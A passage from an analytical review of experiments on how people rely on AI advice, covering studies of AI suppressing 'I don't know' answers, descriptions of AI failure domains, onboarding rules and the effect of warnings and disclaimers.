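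### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The experiments so far tested what people believe about an assistant, but having an assistant might also change how people judge their own limits. For Sosa, suspending judgement is part of managing those limits. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that measured how often people suspended judgement with and without AI.

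All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The experimenters had chosen details that people seldom write about online, and the model got them wrong almost every time, so good answers from the model couldn't explain a drop in "I don't know" responses.

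In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with the recorded answers.

By the second of these figures, almost nobody admitted ignorance, but people may still have known what they did and didn't remember. Someone who types "green" because the assistant said so may be aware that she can't remember the turtle herself. The coding rule also counted any attempt as an answer, including a hesitant "green?". And participants in these two experiments faced no penalty for a wrong answer, so they had little reason to withhold one.

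The third experiment, which the paper calls Study 2, addressed some of these doubts by asking people how confident they were. Without AI or payment, people got 28% of the questions right, and their average confidence was 30 out of 100, which nearly matches their accuracy if read as a percentage. With AI, correct answers fell to 10% while confidence rose to 76, so people greatly overestimated how well they were doing.

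They also got fewer questions right while answering more of them, so some must have accepted a wrong answer from the assistant in place of a correct one they had or would have reached alone. This is unusual compared with older research on advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in those studies typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

### The effects of payment and of unrequested advice

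Study 2 also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. Study 3 repeated this with a reminder on every question and left out the confidence ratings in case they had encouraged guessing. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

| Study and payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
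|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In all three studies, people who had AI gave more correct answers when they were paid for accuracy. In the two studies where they could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked less often when paid. In Study 3, for example, they asked about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Paid participants also said "I don't know" more often in the last two studies. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it. That inference is reasonable for the extra correct answers people gave when paid, but payment closed only a small part of the difference.

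The payment rule also gives a standard for when to answer. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered 59% of the questions and got 46% of those right, so they would have come close to breaking even, losing about 3 cents on average over six questions. Those with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 17% of those right, so they would have lost about 36 cents. Participants without AI judged quite well when to answer, while comparable participants with AI and the same incentives judged badly.

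Displaying the advice automatically changed little. Unpaid participants in Study 4 declined advice on just 1% of the questions, though people might have been expected to give less weight to advice they hadn't asked for, or to see it only after forming their own view. The result matters for Ruth because she may receive advice without deciding whether to ask the assistant or the pharmacist, as when she searches the web for her father's tablets and an AI summary appears above the results.

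### Two kinds of overconfidence

Inflated confidence can lead people to reject right answers or to accept wrong ones. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) argued in *Knowing About Knowing* that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate themselves, can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. A person who thinks too highly of her own judgement has less reason to accept advice, so she is likely to reject right answers. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, confidence rose after people received advice, and higher confidence was associated with accepting wrong answers. Teaching people to be less confident in their own judgement might therefore help the first person but do little for the second, who needs to be less confident in the assistant.

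Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the second pattern with a different kind of question. In three experiments, 1,372 people took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer that a little thought exposes. The experimenters secretly varied whether the AI answered correctly. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

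Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They propose that AI now acts as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. The evidence can be explained without such a large theory, since people also copy answers from friends and encyclopedias. A viewer who has forgotten the colour of a turtle in a film can't work it out by thinking, so accepting the assistant's answer may be the best she can do. But a person can check the answer to a puzzle in her head, so people who were confident in wrong puzzle answers didn't have this excuse. Most of them must not have checked.

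### If the assistant had been better

Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong, and participants didn't know this. Most people are used to assistants that are usually right about films, so following the advice here was a mistake in the same sense as trusting a normally reliable friend on a day when he is wrong about everything.

Stronger models would also have given better advice. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six questions, and all three answered at least three of them correctly, including a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. If an assistant had got four of the six right, a paid participant who copied every answer would have gained 20 cents instead of losing money. People working alone got less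 than a third of the questions right, so they would have done better by copying that assistant.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a good assistant would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. It probably would, because participants weren't told the correct answers, and Jones and colleagues found that people in that position follow good and bad assistants about equally. The same behaviour would then help with one model and harm with another, and users wouldn't know which they had.

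Users might find this out by asking more than one assistant. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but all three of the stronger models got this wrong. ChatGPT said she drove a scooter, Gemini said she had no car of her own, and Claude said she drove a Toyota Auris. Magnus thought that consulting several chatbots adds little, but here the conflicting answers would have given a user good reason to say "I don't know."

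## Experiments that tell users where an AI system fails

In Jones and colleagues' study, students learned little about an unreliable assistant unless they saw the correct answers. It might be simpler to tell people where a system is weak. Researchers have tried this with image and text classifiers and, more recently, with language models.

### A warning beside the doubtful answers

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment with 225 people on three tasks. Some participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, some sorted satellite images into ten types, and some identified birds from ten species. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answer to every item, and 25 saw the AI's answers and descriptions of its weaknesses. The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention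 check.

Each participant answered 30 items. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set the number of mistakes each person saw. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items. The other ten items came from two groups of five on which the AI was weak, and it got two right in one group and one in the other. In the bird task, one weak group consisted of two species of wren and the other of two species of woodpecker. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When an item from a weak group came up, people in the third condition saw a message giving the AI's accuracy on items of that type or how often it confused the two species.

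People who had the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone on reviews (95% confidence interval for the gain, 6 to 22 percentage points) and birds (0 to 16 points). There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the descriptions, because the people working alone had no AI either. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant overall difference in any task between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers, which is the fairer comparison. But with about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

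The descriptions did clearly help people with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, so bad advice evidently misled some of them. People who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. They had the competence to tell the two species apart, and the description helped them see when to use it.

Cabrera and colleagues also noticed a side effect they hadn't predicted. People who saw the descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more for ordinary items, perhaps because its mistakes now looked confined to a few places. Compared with people working without the AI, accuracy on ordinary reviews was 3 to 24 points higher for people with only the AI and 10 to 31 points higher for people who also had the descriptions. However, these ranges overlap a lot, and the researchers reported no significant difference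 between the two groups that had the AI. If the effect is real, it is an advantage over a general warning, which gives people no reason to rely on any answer more.

The descriptions changed what people did about the woodpeckers, but those two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or how likely they said they were to use it again.

The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. They argued this wouldn't affect the comparison, since both groups heard the same figure. But only one group then saw descriptions that partly corrected the figure. The descriptions might help less if people were told the AI's true average accuracy at the start.

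### What the descriptions were worth

Because the researchers fixed the AI's mistakes, it is possible to work out how much a perfectly sensible user could have gained. Someone who accepts every answer gets 19 + 2 + 1 = 22 right. Suppose instead that she accepts the AI's answers to the ordinary items and answers the ten doubtful ones herself, getting a share q of them right. Her expected score is

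19 + 10q

This is better than 22 only if q is greater than the AI's accuracy across the two weak groups, which is 0.3. She gets 26 if q is 0.7, but if q is 0.2 she gets 21 and would have done better to ignore the warning.

In a two-option task, users can also respond to the warning by reversing the AI's answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is correct on 20% of a certain type of review, the opposite answer is correct on 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right without reading any reviews. Reversal isn't possible with ten species of bird, since ruling out one leaves nine. But if a message names the two species the AI confuses, and the AI's mistakes stay within that pair, the choice narrows to two and even a user who guesses would have a q of 0.5.

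| What the user does with the ten doubtful items | Expected score out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answers | 22 |
| Answers them herself, q = 0.2 | 21 |
| Answers them herself, q = 0.5 | 24 |
| Answers them herself, q = 0.7 | 26 |
| Reverses the AI's answers (two options only) | 26 |
| Looks up the correct answers | 29 |

The participants who judged reviews did much worse than this. People working alone got 56% of the doubtful reviews right. If people with the descriptions had matched that and accepted the AI's answers to the rest, they would have averaged 24.6 out of 30, or 82%. Instead they averaged less than the 73% they could have got by accepting every answer. They did no better than the other groups on the doubtful reviews, and they probably also rejected good advice on the ordinary ones.

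Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these participants didn't know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. Perhaps they took "20% accurate" to mean that the answer was worthless, although in a choice between two options it is as informative as "80% accurate".

People had little to gain from the AI's help with satellite images. Those who got 90% right alone would average 27 out of 30, and combining their skill with the AI's in the best way would raise that to 28.

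Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who can get a better one. Ruth probably can't work out for herself whether a tablet is safe with her father's blood thinner, but she can phone a pharmacist. The participants had to answer and had nobody to ask, so the experiment leaves out what may be the main benefit of knowing a system's weaknesses. If they had been able to look up ten answers, the descriptions would have been very useful, because looking up the ten doubtful items gives a score of 29, whereas looking up ten at random gives an average of 24.7.

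### Learning to recognise a failure domain

Cabrera and colleagues' participants also didn't have to recognise doubtful items, because a message appeared beside each one. Ruth has to notice for herself that a question about wine with dinner may be about combining medicines. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this skill through examples.

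Participants in one experiment answered questions about passages from Wikipedia with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. In training, 50 people answered nine questions, each on a different topic. After each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two related examples and a list of typical words. They then wrote down a lesson, such as "the AI is good at questions about soccer."

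The researchers chose the nine examples using a model of how people learn. In this model, people who meet a new question remember similar examples and apply the lesson from them if the question is close enough. Otherwise they follow their old habits. A program adds examples one at a time, always choosing the one that would reduce the learner's errors most. The researchers proved that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of examples. But the proof assumes that learners never apply a lesson too broadly.

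Only half of the 50 participants described the AI's strengths and weaknesses correctly. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was only good at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

The test had 15 questions, and the AI was right on seven of them. For each question, trained participants could write their own answer or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. This is like Ruth's choice between asking her assistant and going straight to the pharmacist. The researchers scored answers out of 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Trained participants averaged 58.2. An untrained group averaged 57.6, but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

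Participants who had written correct lessons averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who hadn't. This doesn't prove that the lessons helped, since careful people may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly.

Participants with correct lessons scored only 53% on the questions they handed over to the AI, although their lessons were on the screen throughout the test. They would have scored about 47% by handing over questions at random, because the AI was right on seven of 15, and 100% by handing over only questions on topics where the AI was always right. Mozannar and colleagues observed that participants often didn't follow their own recommendations. Some may not have recognised a question's topic, and others may have handed over whatever they found hard, regardless of what they knew about the AI, as Ruth did on the night the pharmacy was closed.

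Describing where an AI system fails and acting on that description therefore seem to be separate abilities. In Sosa's terms, which the researchers didn't use, only acting on the description shows that a person's judgement about risk is guiding her choices.

### Practice at finding mistakes

Examples can also give people a misleading picture of a system. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested 234 people on telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI gave its own answer and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants judged ten reviews, did an exercise with eight more, and then judged another ten. In the exercise, most of them debugged the AI by correcting its highlights and deciding whether its answer was right, and then saw what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

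The debugging exercise didn't help people judge when to rely on the AI, although the researchers had hoped it would. Accuracy among people who did the exercise fell from 67% to 63%. When they had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. They also became slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so they hadn't become better at telling good advice from bad.

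Switching fell most among people who saw the AI's mistakes first, from 43% to 29%. But follow-up tests didn't confirm this, and the changes didn't differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group. Tiredness may have caused some of the decline, as sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. As in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, trust scores didn't change significantly.

The choice of examples may explain why people used good advice less. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews in the main task but on only four of the eight in the exercise. Someone who took the exercise as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. Even before the exercise, participants thought it was right only about six times in ten.

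The exercise also didn't show people which kinds of reviews to watch for. Its lesson was that the AI and its highlights can be wrong, which is close to a general warning. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, by contrast, trainees saw a particular kind of failure and then looked for that kind more often.

### Putting the failures into words

Half of the people in the 2021 experiment couldn't describe the AI's failures correctly, so two of the experiment's researchers and several others wrote a program to do it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the program, which starts with data on when people relied on an AI and when they should have. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to change whether they rely on the AI. A language model describes each group,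 and the program looks for counterexamples so that the model can improve the description. In one example, the model first described a set of pictures as highways at night. After the program showed it a busy city street that wasn't in the set, it added that the highways had little traffic.

The first task was to decide whether blurred road pictures contained a traffic light. People with the AI but no training got 77.2% right, slightly less than people working alone. People who had learned the program's rules from examples got 82.6% right, a significant improvement. Another group practised on examples picked with an older program and found out whether they and the AI had been right, but saw no rules, and they got 80.4% right. The gap of about two points between the two trained groups is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, so practice with feedback may account for part of the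 benefit.

All participants, even those without training, saw a card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of picture, including 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four, and 86% for those with none. But a failure domain is only useful to people who can recognise it before they know the answer, and anyone who knew which of these categories applied would already know whether the picture contained a traffic light.

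In the second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Training made no difference. People got 75.0% right without it and 74.4% with it. Some people got no training but saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a question matched one of the rules. They got 69.8% right and took six seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

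Mozannar and colleagues thought training had failed in this task because people working alone got only 53% right, compared with 73% for the AI. This fits the calculation above, in which people gain by overriding the AI only where they are more accurate than it is. The researchers also suggested that users could already recognize some of GPT-3.5's weak answers from its explanations, for instance when it wrote that it was unclear which president a question meant.

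### How concentrated are a language model's errors?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the training hadn't helped with exam questions. Perhaps the errors of language models are too scattered to teach. To check this, they defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

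error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

A group is worth teaching users about if it has both a large share of the errors and a high error ratio. For their experiment, Cabrera and colleagues designed a simulated AI whose failures were unusually easy to describe. It made eight errors, seven of them in the weak groups, so those groups had 88% of the errors and an error ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3.

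Errors were less concentrated in the real language models. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills where the model got at least one answer in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11%. (They left a further skill with 0% accuracy out of the analysis.) A user who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill would still have no warning of most of its errors. Sorting the problems another way might capture more of the errors, but people would also have to be able to recognise the groups.

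Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the known weak groups. A language model rated how well the methods' descriptions matched those groups on a scale from 1 to 5. The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25, and the researchers judged that descriptions rated 3 often left out important details. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored higher, averaging up to 4.5. So the people who answered exam questions in 2023 may have been learning inaccurate descriptions.

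They also questioned how the 2023 study measured success. A person may correctly decide not to use the AI for a question and then get it wrong herself, which would make the training look useless. In their own experiment, 20 people instead decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, learned about its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large. People without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

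But the experiment had no control group, and seeing the questions a second time may have helped. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. Participants only had to say whether they would use the AI. In the 2021 experiment, people who could describe the AI's failures still gave it the wrong questions.

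The results also varied widely by subject. For a set of questions about general facts, correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%. For questions about moral scenarios they fell from 64% to 12%, and for machine learning from 50% to 8%. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. This resembles the overly broad lessons people wrote in 2021, although here the participants didn't write the descriptions themselves.

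### Matching abilities to jobs

All of these experiments described an AI by the kinds of question it gets wrong. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) proposed describing it by underlying abilities, such as memory and planning, so that an employer could predict how well it would do on work that nobody has tested it on. They compared this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights.

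To build such profiles, they had two language models rate how much of each ability about 19,500 test questions required. From the answers of six AI systems, they then estimated each system's level on eight abilities. Separately, 410 employees in six fields chose the most important activities in their jobs and the abilities that mattered most for each. A system's suitability for an activity, S, is then

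log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where each c is the system's level on one ability, on a logarithmic scale, and each w is the importance of that ability to the activity. The weights add up to 1.

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Their average level was highest for knowledge of facts (5.6) and lowest for keeping track of objects (0.3). Since S is a kind of average, it can hide such a weakness. An activity that needed these two abilities equally would get a log S of about 2.9, the same as if the systems were moderately good at both. An employer can adjust the formula to give weak abilities more influence, but has to decide how much.

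The profiles are also better at comparing systems than at identifying which work suits them. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, mainly because employees thought almost all the activities needed similar abilities. Prunty and colleagues describe S as a way to choose promising tasks for a trial. S doesn't estimate how often a system will succeed, and they didn't test whether people who see a profile rely on the system more appropriately.

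They also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. The numbers from Cabrera and colleagues' experiment support this. Their simulated AI got 22 of 30 items right, and someone who looked up the ten doubtful items would have 29 right. Suppose a better AI got 24 right but its six errors could be anywhere. Someone who looked up ten of its answers at random would find two errors on average and have 26 right.

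### When a description goes out of date

A description of an AI's failures is useful only while it remains accurate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had different numbers of weak skills on the same school mathematics problems, so someone switching between them would need to learn a new list of weaknesses. Mozannar and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that, in general, users have to update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes.

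Cabrera and colleagues explain that failures are difficult to fix because fixing one problem can make a model fail somewhere else, and the data needed for a fix may be expensive or hard to collect. They suggest that developers test each new version and publish new descriptions with it. In Prunty and colleagues' method, the profile of the AI and the requirements of the job are separate, so an update only requires measuring the AI again. None of these experiments changed the AI partway through, so they don't show how quickly people would stop relying on an old description.

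How much harm an outdated description does depends on how people use it. Suppose an update makes Cabrera and colleagues' AI 95% accurate on the ten doubtful items as well. Someone who accepted every answer would then average 28.5 out of 30. Someone who kept answering those ten items herself, with a q of 0.7, would still get 26. Someone who kept reversing the AI's answers on them would drop from 26 to 19.5. Someone who looked up all ten would still get 29 and would only have wasted some effort.

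## Experiments with general warnings and risk information

A notice that an AI system can make mistakes takes almost no effort to add, and it stays true after updates that could make a description of the system's failures out of date. ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Users have to work out for themselves which information to check.

### The standard notice

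*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases, choosing between two conditions. The researchers put signs of both conditions into every case, so neither diagnosis was clearly right. After choosing, the student read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then switch. One group saw the warning prominently displayed and the other didn't.

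Students switched in 15.9% of diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, so "fail" is a strong word for this result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, which very roughly means the notice could have cut the switching rate to as low as 8% or raised it to as high as 32%.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest a "behavioural floor": the students already gave so little weight to ChatGPT's advice that a warning couldn't lower it much further. As evidence, they report an average weight of advice of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in a review of earlier experiments. But with only two options, a student either switches completely or doesn't switch at all, so the 0.15 is the same figure as the rate of switching. This makes it hard to compare with results from tasks in which people can move part of the way towards the advice.

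If there is such a floor, other people may be well above it. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, most people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its view, so a warning would have had much more room to make them cautious.

The notice may have made students slightly more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice gave an explanation, compared with 51% of those without it (p = 0.059). The trial can't show whether this extra thought was useful. The cases had no clear answer, so nobody could count how often students rejected good advice or accepted bad advice.

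### Warnings that improved discrimination

An older experiment had a better result. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 American adults GPT-3.5's answers to general questions. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Six were true, six contained small fabrications and six contained large ones. One large fabrication changed the correct answer, white, to "a brilliant shade of neon green". With every answer, about half the participants also saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

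The warning left the average rating of true answers at about 4.0. It lowered the rating of small fabrications from 3.29 to 3.13, and of large ones from 2.56 to 2.30. People recognised 57% of the large fabrications with the warning and 48% without it. They recognised 32% of the small ones with the warning and 25% without it.

The general warning in this experiment helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than making them reject both alike, as the user did in the example of the hundred answers. It didn't indicate where the errors were, so it probably prompted people to use knowledge they already had. As Nahar and colleagues point out, extra motivation can't help someone who lacks the ability or knowledge to spot a fabrication. A warning might make Ruth look harder and notice a neon green tablet, but she would still be unable to judge an answer about the blood thinner.

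The conditions also made the warning more likely to work. Two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications, and the researchers asked participants about the accuracy of every answer. Still, the warning didn't significantly change how often people clicked "like" or "share" on false answers, although with the warning they clicked "dislike" on more of them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people used advice from GPT-4o. They gave 400 American adults two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read the advice and answered again. They earned a bonus for accuracy. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

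One group saw the advice unaltered. A second saw each piece of advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had generated with less certainty. A fourth group got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases in which the participant had already chosen the AI's answer. The last two columns show discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from these rates.

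| Form of the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With the disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. People were 1.17 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice when the advice was plain, and 1.62 times as likely when it came with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

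This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two questions. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, so one result at this significance level could easily be chance. People's final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the disclaimer and plain advice.

The disclaimer also didn't improve discrimination on the jars. People moved less towards the AI's estimate when they saw the disclaimer. They fully adopted unhelpful estimates 21% of the time instead of 32%, but they also seemed to adopt helpful ones less often (39% instead of 47%, not a significant difference). Perhaps the disclaimer helped only with logic because people can reread an argument and find the flaw, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, they found the flaws quickly, since the disclaimer added less time than either of the other two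 changes.

Across all four groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer partly corrected this. When people with the disclaimer followed the AI, their confidence rose less if the advice was bad. They also found the advice less helpful than the plain group did, but didn't rate it as significantly less accurate. So their behaviour on the logic questions may have improved without much change in what they thought of the AI's accuracy. Similarly, Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions helped with woodpeckers but left trust ratings unchanged.

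The session took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect a disclaimer to lose its effect as users get used to it. Asking users whether they still notice it may not show whether it still works. In a small survey for *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a paragraph. The average rating was 3.26 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in a banner at the top, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

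### Distrusting AI but believing the article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who distrust AI are harder to mislead with it, in two experiments with 603 and 620 American adults. Most participants read an article defending trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article on instructions to be one-sided. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information and how far they agreed with claims that the article supported.

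In the first experiment, some people read a 174-word passage before an article, explaining that AI systems reflect human biases and sometimes produce false information. They trusted AI less than people who hadn't read the passage, but the article persuaded them just as much. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the article, but the notice had no significant effect on their trust or agreement.

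The second article contained invented evidence, including a nonexistent professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. This time the passage was longer and warned that AI can make up statistics, quotes and studies. It lowered trust again, but its effect on agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.071). A short correction after the article, stating that much of the evidence was wrong, did reduce agreement. Spearing and colleagues couldn't distinguish the views of people who got both the passage and the correction from those of people who had never read the article.

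The correction had only a slightly larger effect than the passage (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.25), and the difference wasn't significant, so these results don't support the simple conclusion that corrections work and warnings don't. The second passage may have helped a little because it named the kinds of evidence that the article faked, which made it closer to a description of a failure domain than the first passage was.

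Spearing and colleagues suggest that distrust did so little because readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Their results also point to another explanation, which is that an argument can seem good whoever makes it, so discrediting the author may not weaken it much. Some participants read the same article under the name of a human author, Alex Kennedy, and it persuaded them about as much as it persuaded people who thought ChatGPT had written it. Distrust might affect Ruth more when her assistant simply tells her that two medicines are safe together, because a bare factual answer gives her no argument to assess.

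### Cards about the risks of health advice

A company could also tell users about particular risks. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this, with preregistered hypotheses and 500 American adults randomly assigned to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it.

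Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. In one example, a person asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband. One group from each pair also read cards about the causes of these risks, such as that a model generates text by probability and that its sources are hard to trace.

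Everyone then looked at the same five scripted conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they filled in an 11-item questionnaire about trusting AI assistants with health matters and rated how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

The cards lowered trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read any of them averaged 2.73, compared with 3.13 for people who saw only the notice (d = −0.45). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw only the notice would be more trusting about 62% of the time. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (p = 0.021), although both used examples about health. Explaining the causes made no significant difference (p = 0.071).

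Zhou and colleagues also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was instead lower with the cards (3.85) than without them (3.97), though the difference could be due to chance.

### Who changed, and for which tasks

Results varied with participants' knowledge of AI, which Zhou and colleagues had tested with two questions before the experiment. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more.

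The effect on confidence depended even more on knowledge. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the cards lowered confidence by nearly 0.6 points among people who got both questions wrong and raised it by nearly 0.3 points among people who got both right. The cards also tended to lower confidence in people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. These analyses were exploratory, and of the three significant interactions, only the one between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

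Zhou and colleagues treat higher confidence as the goal, so they count the loss of confidence among less knowledgeable people as a possible harm. It could also be an improvement, because someone who wrongly thought she knew when to rely on AI, and now has doubts, has a more accurate view of her own ability. Whether she is better off depends on what she does next, such as asking a pharmacist or giving up on good advice.

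The researchers also asked how comfortable people would be using an AI model or a traditional web search for five kinds of task. Compared with the notice alone, the cards shifted preferences away from AI for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help managing a condition or impairment (d = −0.30). The shift for therapeutic support was nearly as large (d = −0.25) but not quite significant. Preferences changed little for lifestyle advice (d = −0.11) or companionship (d = −0.07).

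This might mean that people applied the warnings selectively, becoming more careful where a factual mistake could do most harm. But Zhou and colleagues tested each task separately and didn't report whether the effects differed between tasks. Companionship was the only task for which people preferred AI to web search in every group. That is little evidence of whether they had weighed its risks, because web search offers little companionship. The result might have been different if they had compared AI with a friend.

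### What lower trust leaves open

The experiment measured attitudes, including whether people would feel comfortable acting on AI's advice, but nobody had to accept or reject an answer. The questionnaire came soon after cards that described the advice as risky, so some people may have given the answers they thought were expected. Even if their trust really fell, that would not show that they would make better decisions. In the example of the hundred answers, both better-informed users became more cautious, but only the one who knew the failure domain made better decisions.

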